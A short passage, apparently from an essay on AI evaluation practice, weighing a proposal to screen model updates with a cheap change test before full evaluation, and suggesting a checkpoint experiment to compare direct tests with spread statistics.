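Richter and colleagues suggest screening updates with a test of change that needs few resources, then running a full evaluation when the test detects something. This makes sense if full evaluations are resource-intensive, but it is risky if updates that pass the screen skip full evaluation. If the screen missed 20% of harmful updates, those updates would go into use without further tests. Regular full evaluations would limit how long they stayed in use.

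An experiment could settle the factual part of the disagreement. Researchers could save every checkpoint of a continually updated model, run direct tests and compute spread statistics on each, and later check which of the two better predicted the failures users reported. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.
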